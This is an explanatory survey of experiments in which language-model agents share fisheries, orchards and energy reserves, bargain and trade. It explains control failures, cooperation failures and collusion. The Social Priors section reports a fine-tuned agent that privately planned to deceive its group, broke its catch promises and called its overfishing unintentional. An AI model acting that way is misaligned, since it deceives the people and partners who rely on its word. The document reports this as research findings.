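# Language-model agents acting for different people in experiments on cooperation, bargaining and markets

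## What are these experiments, and what can go wrong in them?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as words. The program gives the model a written description of a situation (the prompt), the model writes a reply, and the program turns the reply into a move, such as an offer of $55 for a bicycle or a catch of ten tons of fish. The program then tells the model what the other players did and prompts it for its next move.

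An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Companies already sell agents that shop for a customer or answer customers on behalf of a shop. When both sides of a transaction use agents, the agents have to deal with each other. Their principals' interests usually overlap in part and clash in part. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Two fishing firms both lose if their lake runs out of fish, but each would like the larger catch. Game theorists call this kind of situation a mixed-motive game.

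Researchers have built small, artificial versions of such situations and had language models take part in them. The experiments broadly concern shared resources, bargaining or marketplaces. In the shared-resource experiments, each agent decides how much to take from, or contribute to, a resource the whole group depends on. Most groups have four to ten members, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used groups of up to 256.

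In bargaining experiments, two agents talk until they agree on a deal or give up. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over real cars, houses and electronic devices. The buyer agent knew its budget, the seller agent knew the wholesale cost, both knew the retail price, and they had at most 30 rounds to settle. Zhu and colleagues describe this haggling as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, but that is true only of the price once a sale is certain. If a camera cost the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so two agents that walk away lose $40 that the people they represent could have divided.

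A marketplace experiment has many buyers and sellers, so an agent must also find possible partners and choose among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated two-sided market, a platform where customers and businesses find each other, as on Amazon. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The agents can search, send messages, fetch new ones, propose an order and pay. At the start, the customer's agent does not know which businesses can fill the order or what they charge, and the business's agent does not know what the customer can afford.

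### The social dilemma

Most of the shared-resource experiments have the same structure underneath. In a social dilemma each player gains by not cooperating, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. The public goods game is the standard laboratory version. Each of N players starts with e tokens and privately decides how many of them, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Player i ends with

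(e − c_i) + α · Σc / N

tokens, where Σc is the sum of everyone's contributions and 1 < α < N.

A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back α/N. Because α is less than N, that return is less than 1, so the player loses by contributing no matter what the others do. The group as a whole gets back α, which is more than 1, so the same contribution makes the group richer.

With four players, 20 tokens each and α = 2, each contributed token becomes two tokens in the pot, and every player, including the giver, receives half a token. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, the experimenter doubles it to 160, and everyone ends with 40. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each player receives 30, so the three givers end with 30 and the fourth with 50. Economists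 call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. If only one player gives everything and the other three give nothing, the giver ends with 10, compared with 20 if it had also given nothing. Whether the other three give everything or nothing, a player who gives everything ends with 10 fewer tokens than if it had given nothing.

The experiments with language models vary these numbers. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 3, so an agent gets back 0.3 of each token it contributes. Willis and colleagues have agents contribute everything or nothing and set the multiplier at 2 for every group size, so a contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. A contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, as in the example above, but less than a hundredth in a group of 256,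 even though the group as a whole still receives double the contribution.

Nearly all of these games last for several rounds (ten in *Social Catalysts*, twenty in Willis and colleagues' version), so an agent may have a selfish reason to contribute early on if it expects the others to respond in kind. That reason is gone in the last round if everyone knows it is the last. A contribution in round two therefore does not by itself show that an agent is generous or has misunderstood the game.

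One common relative of the public goods game is the common-pool resource game, in which players harvest a stock that regrows, and ruin it if they take too much. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month, so a full lake refills as long as each agent takes no more than 10 tons a month.

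The collective-risk game adds a threshold. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which six players with 40 units each contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a chance, set in advance by the experimenters, that a catastrophe destroys everything the players have kept.

### Control failure and cooperation failure

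Principals can do badly in such an experiment for two different reasons. In a control failure, an agent serves its own principal badly, either because its aims differ from the principal's or because it lacks the skill. In a cooperation failure, the agents together reach an outcome that is worse for their principals than one they could have reached jointly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) introduced this distinction in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* and built a formal theory on it.

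Control failures are easiest to see in bargaining. A buyer agent that agrees to a price above its budget has failed its principal, and so has a seller agent that sells below cost. Zhu and colleagues included one setting in which the buyer's budget was only 80% of the wholesale cost. Any deal there breaks the buyer's limit, the seller's, or both, so the agents should walk away. A low rate of completed deals is therefore a good sign in that setting, which a deal rate averaged over many settings can hide.

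Sourbut and colleagues illustrate cooperation failure with two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both cars pick the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other car is also there, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beach road. So both take the autobahn and get 6 in total, when splitting up would have given 8, even though neither has made a mistake. A control failure in this example would be a car that takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the view, or one that ends up on the beach road because it cannot work out the better route.

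The cars also show that "worse for their principals" can mean worse in total or worse for each principal. Splitting up raises the total, but the passenger on the beach road gets 2 instead of 3. Both passengers do better than in the traffic jam only if the cars take turns over many trips, which gives each an average of 4. The distinction hardly matters in the public goods game, because when everyone contributes, the total is higher and each player is better off than when nobody does. It matters a lot in markets, where an agent that talks a seller down by $20 moves $20 from one principal to another without changing the total. The agents have not failed to cooperate, though the seller may well have a complaint about its own agent.

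### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A second way to sort failures is by the agents' interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't work together. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model and 40 runs are few, so the rates mean little for current systems. The mechanism is still clear enough, since each driver followed the rule it had learned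 and together they blocked the ambulance.

Conflict is a failure of cooperation among agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for at least one player without being worse for another. This includes both wars and overfishing a lake until it is empty. A milder example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user very well, but if every assistant did it, nobody could get a table.

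Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group have reason to oppose, as when competing firms keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, many of which began to use price-setting algorithms (not language models) in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, adoption raised margins by 28%. This outcome was better for the station owners than competition. An experimenter who measures only what the principals earn will score collusion as a success, so the experiment also has to measure what happens to customers.

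In these terms, cooperation failure covers both miscoordination and conflict, and collusion is the opposite problem. Control failure is not on the list because Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out problems that could arise in the same way with a single agent, such as an agent ignoring its principal's wishes. They stress that agents that serve their principals faithfully can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but see no such reason for optimism about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

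### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players, shows how control and cooperation interact. The two agents play once, choosing at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is what the row agent earns for its principal, and the second is what the column agent earns.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
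| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

(This is a public goods game in disguise. Give two players 3 tokens each, multiply the pot by 4/3, let them put in all or nothing, and subtract 2 from every payoff at the end.)

Suppose both principals tell their agents to earn as much for them as possible. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects, so an agent that follows its instructions defects. Two such agents earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. This is not a failure of control, because both agents did what their principals asked.

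Now suppose that both agents cooperate out of some habit left over from their training, whatever their principals told them. Each principal earns 2, which is more than with obedient agents, but could have had 3 given what the other agent did. Judging control means holding the other side's choice fixed and asking whether the agent did the best it could for its principal, and by that standard both agents failed. They did as well as possible on cooperation, which is judged by letting both choices change together. A researcher who looks only at the payoffs would conclude that there was no cooperation problem, but the problem is still there and will appear as soon as a developer makes the agents better at following instructions.

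In the last case, one agent cooperates out of habit while the other follows its instructions. The first earns its principal 0, the worst result in the table, and the second earns its principal 3. The habit gained each principal an extra point when both agents had it, but here it exposes one of them to exploitation. Whether the habit helps or hurts a principal depends on which agent the other side sends, and the principal often can't know that beforehand.

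Faithful agents could earn 2 each if someone changed the game, for example by letting them sign a binding agreement. Sourbut and colleagues take roughly this view. They argue that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be in one.

The cooperation rate, the share of all choices that are cooperative, is useful for describing how a model behaves but is a poor guide to how any particular principal fared. It is the main measure in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which compares people with language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a rate of 50% could come from a pair that cooperates together in half of the rounds and defects together in the other half, so that each agent averages 1.5. It could also come from a pair in which one agent always cooperates and averages 0 while the other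 always defects and averages 3. *CoopEval* (2026) tests agents on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and the same caution applies to treating a cooperative group there as a well-served one.

### Who the agents act for

In much of this research the agents have no principal, so the results cannot show that an agent served its principal badly. The experiments differ on this point more than their descriptions suggest, because researchers of every kind like to introduce their work by mentioning assistants that act for users.

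In some experiments, agents act for real people. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. The agents then ran a week-long market in which the owners could not intervene, and afterwards people met to hand over the goods. One employee discovered that the agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Real people have wishes and circumstances that are missing from the prompt, and only they can notice when a purchase doesn't suit them.

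In two other studies, people wrote the instructions themselves. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues held an international competition in which entrants wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other, in what MIT Sloan describes as a massive round-robin tournament. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents in an experimental market. They found that people differ considerably in machine fluency, their term for the skill of getting an agent to pursue what one wants. Imas and colleagues describe a chain from the principal to an instruction, then to the agent, its action and the outcome. Control can fail at the instruction too, because an agent can follow a badly written instruction exactly and still not do what the principal wanted.

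Other experiments have fictional principals, who exist only as text or data. The buyer agent in Zhu and colleagues' study is told that it is a negotiation assistant with a certain budget, but no buyer is waiting for the product. The customers and businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* are synthetic data. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each of whom has picked a model and a general attitude, selfish or collective, for it to follow. The advantage of fictional principals is that the experimenters wrote down their interests, so they can check precisely whether an agent respected them. With a real person, it can be hard to say what the right purchase would have been. The disadvantage is that a fictional buyer has no wishes or belongings beyond those in the prompt, whereas a real buyer might already own the snowboard that an agent buys.

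The remaining experiments have no principal, and many of the best-known results on shared resources come from them. The prompt in Piatti and colleagues' fishing game begins "You are John, a fisherman", and gives John the goal of maximising his own income over many months. The model plays John rather than acting for him, so the game can't show whether an agent's aims differ from its principal's. It can still show whether the model pursued John's stated goal competently, and whether the five fishermen together did worse than they could have, which would be a failure of cooperation.

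Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt gives the player no character and does not state the player's goal, although it does say that the group "must" reach its target. A model that pays into the pool at its own expense under this prompt has not disobeyed any instruction, and it may reasonably have read "must" as the instruction. Huynh and colleagues therefore also ran a version with plainer wording that told the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. In that version, a contribution that cannot raise the player's payoff does go against what the experimenters asked for.

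## Do groups of agents keep a shared resource alive?

Some groups keep a shared resource alive, but the outcome depends heavily on the model, how the experimenters describe the game, and the other members of the group. Five copies of a good model from 2024 could keep a simulated lake stocked with fish for a year. In a harder game from 2026, where agents shared an apple orchard, every group of every model picked it bare.

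### The fishing lake

The fishing game from Piatti and colleagues is part of GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). It runs for up to 12 simulated months. Each month, five agents privately choose a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program deals the fish out at random until none are left. A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each agent also writes down what to remember for next month. Then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the lake is dead for the rest of the game.

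The safe catch is 10 tons each only when the lake is full. In general, a group can take half of the stock without shrinking it, because the other half then doubles. If the five agents keep the lake full, each catches 120 tons in a year, compared with 20 if they split the whole lake in the first month.

Overfishing generally reduces an agent's own total catch, even when its four neighbours keep to 10 tons each. If it takes one extra ton, the lake holds two tons less next month, and the agent then has to catch two tons less than usual to refill it. The shortfall doubles with each month the agent waits. Overfishing can still benefit the agent if the game is about to end, though the agents don't know when that is because the prompt only mentions "many months". It can also benefit the agent if the neighbours cut their own catches to refill the lake, or if they are going to empty it anyway.

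GovSim has two other versions with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Fishing | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
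| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No other model in the study got any group to month 12, and most of their groups used up the whole resource in the first month. These models are all old now, so the table is useful mainly for its pattern. GPT-4-turbo always succeeded with fish but never with sheep, although the right numbers are the same in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fish are easier because the agent has to track only the fish, whereas shepherds have to track both sheep and grass.

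A group can also keep a resource alive while harvesting much less than it could. GPT-4o kept the lake alive in every run but caught only 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo caught 109. GPT-4o almost never exceeded the sustainable limit, so it must have left a lot of fish in the lake for no benefit.

Conversation helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that survived most often, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents settled on a limit that the resource could sustain, and sometimes on one stricter than necessary. But the agents first talk after the first catch, so if each takes 20 tons in month one, they empty the lake before they can discuss a limit.

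A second change, based on an idea from moral philosophy called universalization, helped more. Universalization means asking "what if everybody did that?" before acting. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. In the fishing scenario, Claude 3 Haiku went from failing every run to passing every run.

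However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of being told the sustainable limit. The added sentence includes that limit, which is 10 tons for a full lake and which the program recalculates every month, so a model that could not work it out no longer has to.

Piatti and colleagues think most groups failed because the models could not foresee the long-term effects of their catches. They gave each model 150 short problems on each of four skills, such as calculating the limit or predicting what the others would do. Models that did better on these problems also kept the resource alive for longer. This is only moderate evidence that foresight was the skill that mattered, because a stronger model tends to be better at everything.

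### Repeating the experiment with rubbish and mixed groups

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishing game with eight of the original models. It used only three runs per model, but every model passed or failed as it had before. The universalization sentence also worked again for most of the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model not in the original study, emptied the lake in the first month when it wasn't given the sentence and lasted all 12 months when it was.

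Curvo and colleagues built a new version of the game with the same mathematical structure as the fishing game. Five housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable, and removing it takes time and money. Their most surprising result is that more models succeeded with rubbish than with fish. Of the 11 models that played both versions, eight passed every run with rubbish and three passed every run with fish. The agents in the house talked about taking turns, which the agents in the fishing game never did.

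Curvo and colleagues offer two explanations. One is loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The other is that people often share household chores by rota, and that models have picked this up from human writing. Under either explanation, a model that ruins the lake but looks after the house is able to cooperate, but may have failed to identify the lake as a situation that calls for cooperation.

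Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month. The others objected, and it agreed to take 10 tons. The DeepSeek-V3 agents took less than their share where necessary until the lake recovered, and all of these groups reached month 12. With two GPT-4o-minis, one run in three did, and with three or four, the fish stock collapsed almost at once. The other agents could persuade GPT-4o-mini to fish less, but this only helped if there were still fish left after the first month.

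Even if only one agent overfishes and then promises to stop, the whole group must catch less than before to save the lake. If one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The safe catch is now 8 tons each. If the agents go back to 10 tons each, they leave 30 tons in the second month and 10 in the third, and empty the lake in the fourth. Four copies of GPT-4-turbo with one GPT-4o-mini lasted 3.7 months on average, even though groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo are among the best performers in the study.

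### The river and the orchard

The lake is a simple test because the prompt states all the rules and the agents can talk. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder in both respects. Five agents move around a grid, see only nearby squares, and cannot message each other. Each knows its own score but not the others'.

In the first of two games, the river game, agents score by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating, but everyone benefits from a clean river, so it is a public good. In the second, the orchard game, apples grow back without any cleaning, but only where other apples still hang nearby, and they grow back faster when there are more of them. A patch picked bare stays bare until the end of the trial.

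Guo and colleagues hid some of the rules so that no model could know them from its training. To clean the river, an agent has to pick up two of four basic tools in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs have any effect, and different kinds of waste need different pairs. The seven effects can be assigned to the 16 pairs in 57,657,600 ways, each giving a different set of rules. In the orchard, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, and agents can learn how only by eating apples. Ripeness at picking also affects how fast the next apple grows, and the ripeness that makes an apple most valuable may not be the best for regrowth.

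The agents have time to learn, because a game consists of five trials of up to 400 moves on the same map with the same hidden rules, and each agent carries its own written notes from one trial to the next. Guo and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and several smaller open models. Each model played with four copies of itself in just three randomly drawn games of each kind, so only the large differences mean much.

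In the orchard, no group made the apples last a whole trial. Most models stripped the trees early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept their orchard alive much longer because they worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow.

The prompt states that a patch without apples never recovers, so the other models had not simply missed this rule. The models also learned similar shares of the hidden values, with GPT-6-Sol at 78% and Claude at 76% by the last trial. But Claude's agents picked 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6-Sol and less than half for the rest.

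Claude's agents scored 13.5 points each, GPT-6-Sol's 10.2, and the others' between 8 and 10. Most of Claude's lead came from picking apples at the right time, and a smaller part came from keeping the orchard alive longer. Dividing each score by the average value of an apple shows that Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14, so the longer-lived orchard gave each agent about two extra apples.

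Claude's agents also became less restrained over time. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner after that. From the third trial on, almost all of the agents had concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." The rivals were copies of the same model, and many of them were presumably writing similar things.

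Agents did better with the river, because at least some of them always cleaned it. Almost every model's scores rose after the first trial as its agents learned to make the tools. But fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river. Another agent in the same group had cleared 49 squares of waste and eaten nothing.

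When only a few agents clean, the others may be free-riding, or the group may have divided the work sensibly. Guo and colleagues looked at the total amount of cleaning to distinguish the two. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept their rivers about as clean as before and maintained their scores, which suggests that some agents had specialised. Groups of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B cleaned less in later trials and also earned less, which is consistent with free-riding.

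### Why one agent can keep a river clean but not save an orchard

Guo and colleagues then put five different models into one group. At the river, Claude's agent kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew from trial to trial while two of the other models almost stopped cleaning. Claude's score fell far below what it had earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed group still ate more apples than a group of copies of any model except Claude.

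In the orchard, the same model still picked apples when they were most valuable, but it no longer left any to regrow. In one note it wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed group stripped the trees as fast as the weaker models did on their own, and Claude scored no better than the rest.

The difference arises because other agents can undo one agent's restraint but not its cleaning. When an agent cleans a stretch of river, the others may eat the apples that grow as a result, but the river stays clean until new waste drifts in. If an agent leaves an apple on a tree, the next agent to pass can eat it, in which case the restraint has only given the apple to another player.

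One restrained agent can do little to protect the lake. If four agents catch 25 tons each, nothing is left, whatever the fifth does. If each of the four overfishes by up to 2.5 tons, the fifth can make up for it by giving up some or all of its own 10 tons. If they take more than that, the lake shrinks even if the fifth catches nothing.

One agent can sustain a public good alone only if it can do enough of the work. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used, the group needs 120 units and each player has 40, so no player can reach the target alone. Claude's agent may also have had help cleaning the river. In one of the games, it recorded in its notes that three of the other four agents were treating waste too, and that only one never cleaned.

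Claude's behaviour at the river may have been self-sacrifice, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues checked the incentives in both games with groups of GPT-6-Luna, telling some agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. In the orchard, the selfish agents earned more no matter how many of the others were cooperative. At the river, a selfish agent did best if the other four were cooperative. But one cooperative agent among four selfish ones earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish group, because without cleaning there are hardly any apples.

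So an agent that wants apples should clean if nobody else will. Claude's agent earned less than it would have with better partners. To find out whether it gave anything up by cleaning, we would have to compare it with an agent that had the same partners but stopped cleaning.

### A fisherman that makes promises

Agents can't make agreements in either of these games, but they can in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues used it to see what happens when a selfish agent joins a group that already has an agreement. They let four copies of GPT-4o fish together for three months, then added a newcomer prompted to care only about making money and not about whether there would be any fish in future. Across the three versions of the game, the share of runs that reached month 12 fell from 53% to 33%, though all the groups in the fishing version survived. In one run, the newcomer took a large first catch, then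 caught less after the others talked to it.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested an agent that was much harder to persuade. To study what models learn from reading about their own users, they trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads about why people use chatbots. One set of documents presents most users as wanting to help others, while another covers the same kinds of tasks but presents most users as wanting to exploit others. They call the resulting models prosocial and antisocial.

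Five copies of the original Qwen3-32B reached month 12 in all five runs of the fishing game. Kumar and colleagues then replaced one of the five agents. With an antisocial agent in the group, none of 15 runs reached month 12, and the lake lasted 3.7 months on average. With a prosocial agent instead, 14 of 15 runs reached month 12. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23 tons on average, while the prosocial agent and all the original ones took 10 each.

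The antisocial agent also lied. In every run, its private plan for the first month included misleading the others. When it promised to keep to a limit, its next catch exceeded it 82% of the time. In one run, the agent took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to take 10 from then on. It then privately settled on 12 tons, an excess small enough that it "can be easily explained away". It did the same the following month and told the others that the overfishing was unintentional. In the fourth month, it took 15 of the last 30 tons and the fish stock collapsed.

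After the first month of this run, 30 tons remained and grew back to 60, so the safe catch was 6 tons each and Luke's promised catch of 10 was already too high. The other agents must have made up for Luke's overfishing by cutting their own catches well below 10 tons, because the lake could not otherwise have held 30 tons in the fourth month. If Luke caught what it planned, it ended with 69 tons, whereas 12 months at 10 tons would have brought in 120. Luke was instructed to maximise its own long-term income, so it failed by that standard as well as the group's.

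Adding a prosocial agent could not improve survival, because the original groups already survived every time. Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents reached month 12 in only 6 of 15 runs. Training on these documents seems to have damaged the models in some way, and they sometimes replied with text in the style of a document instead of a move. Kumar and colleagues gave every model, including the original, a short course of extra training to repair this, but it did not fix the problem completely.

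There are other reasons to be cautious about the results from the antisocial agent. Kumar and colleagues deliberately trained it on documents that almost all make the same point about people, which is very unlike real training data. The training also changed much more than the model's opinion of its users. The antisocial model scored highest of all the versions on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and was the most willing to help with malicious requests. The 15 runs come from only three trained copies, with five runs each. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, replacing a single agent had a similar effect, but groups of the original OLMo collapsed about half the time even when no agent had been replaced.

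One of their comparisons shows that an agent can deplete a lake without lying about it. They trained another version on texts about AI systems that misbehave, instead of texts about bad users. With one such agent in the group, 5 of 15 runs reached month 12. This agent hardly ever planned to deceive anyone, and it often described its own catches as cooperative.

### Three causes of collapse

A shared resource can run out because the agents do not foresee how it regrows, because one or more of them want more than their share, or because they see others overusing it and sensibly stop holding back. These causes call for different remedies, but you can't tell them apart by watching only the stock. Better arithmetic would help agents that misjudge regrowth, but it would not restrain an agent that wants more than its share.

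Short-sightedness best explains why the weak models in GovSim depleted the shared resource. They were told to earn as much as possible over many months, but they gave up 120 tons to get 20 sooner. Telling them how much they could safely take often changed this.

Newer models can have a milder form of the same problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrew fastest when it was half full. The agents had spare power by day but together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each night. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity. The agents could not talk to each other.

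Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when its maximum regrowth was 11 units or more per round, but all three drained it when the maximum was 10 or about 9. They could have avoided this by switching off some of their less urgent demand or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Instead, in the scarcest setting, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth.

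Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what ideal players would do. A planner who cared about all four agents could keep the reserve healthy in every setting, so the shortage did not make collapse inevitable. Four purely selfish players could also do it if they cared enough about the future. They preserved the reserve when each round counted 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the most wasteful of the three models did. This difference compounds, so a unit of electricity 20 rounds ahead is worth 36% of one today at the 95% rate and 12% at the 90% rate.

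This is good evidence that selfishness alone does not have to ruin a shared resource, and it fits the arithmetic of the lake. It is weaker evidence about what went on in the models. The calculation shows one stable way for selfish players to behave, but there may be another in which everybody grabs because everybody else does. All three models are also fairly cheap, and a stronger model might plan further ahead.

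Selfish aims are clearest where experimenters gave them to the agents, as with the GovSim newcomer and the antisocial Qwen. Nobody had fished before Luke's big first catch, so it can't have been a response to overfishing by the others, but it could have been a response to overfishing that the agent expected. The same training also made the model expect strangers to return less money in a trust game. But Luke's private plans were to take as much as possible under cover of the agreed limit, which seems more like greed than fear that others would overfish.

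Claude's notes from the orchard game show a reasonable reaction to others' overuse. The prompt explains how apples regrow, and Claude left some hanging so that more would grow, but saw others eat them. In the mixed group, it was surely right to stop holding back. The case is sadder among copies of Claude, because five agents that were each willing to wait decided one by one not to. They had no way to reassure each other and no contract or mediator to hold them to a deal. Agents could use a beam to send a rival back to its starting point for a while, but one Claude agent noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

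Even here, it is hard to tell self-interest from a reaction to the other agents. Guo and colleagues' check with GPT-6-Luna suggests that an agent in the orchard earns more points by taking more apples, whatever the others do, and according to the prompt, only an agent's own points count. By that standard, Claude's early restraint was a mistake that it later corrected by taking more. But the comparison between groups suggests that Claude was reacting to the other agents. With the same instructions and maps, it left apples to regrow among copies of itself, at least for the first two trials, but stopped doing so among models that stripped the trees.

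## Do agents cooperate because of the stakes or out of habit?

An agent that contributes its share may have worked out that contributing is worthwhile, or it may contribute whatever the circumstances. The two kinds of agent look alike when copies of one model play together under a single set of rules. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing the stakes or the partners and checking whether the agent's choices change too. Huynh and colleagues changed both in their collective-risk game. Most of their models adjusted to their partners but hardly at all to the size of the risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk of catastrophe.

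### When the target is worth reaching

Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to fill a shared pool to 120. Each pays 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the pool falls short, there is a probability p that they all lose what they have left. They can't talk, but after each round they see what everyone paid.

The cheapest way for the group to reach the target is to pay exactly 120 of its 240 units, which leaves 20 per player. If the group is going to miss the target, anything it pays is wasted, so it should pay nothing. Each player then keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p and otherwise ends with nothing, which averages 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when

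20 > 40(1 − p),

which means when p is above 1/2. At a risk of 90%, a group that pays keeps 20 units per player, while a group that doesn't averages 4. At a risk of 10%, a group that pays nothing averages 36 per player, so giving up 20 units to remove the risk is a bad bargain.

A player cannot reach the target alone, so it should pay nothing if nobody else pays, even when the risk is 90%. If the other five pay 20 each, its own 20 units determine whether the group reaches the target, so it faces the same comparison as the group. When the risk is above 1/2, everyone paying a fair share and nobody paying can therefore both be stable. At high risk, an agent that expects the others to pay has a selfish reason to pay too, so its contribution does not show that it is generous.

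Paying into the pool cannot help anyone when a game has no risk, or late in a game when the pool is already full or can no longer be filled in the remaining rounds. Money paid in these situations is lost, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying it.

### Paying when there is no risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of a kind companies might use to run many agents cheaply. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 levels of risk. The table shows how much the average player paid over a whole game, out of 40 units, rounded to the nearest unit.

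| | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37 | 32 | 34 | 38 |

In the original experiment, which used the same rules with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. The models' payments did not follow this pattern. Grok 4.20 paid more at 90% than at 10%, but most of that difference disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the games with the same prompt.

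A model that pays its fair share at every positive risk could be extremely cautious. A player who dreads ending with nothing might give up 20 units to remove even a 10% risk. Huynh and colleagues calculate that such a player would have to be roughly as cautious as someone who values every doubling of their money equally, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 20 to 40. That would fully explain GPT-5.6 Luna's choices, but not why the other four models paid when there was no risk.

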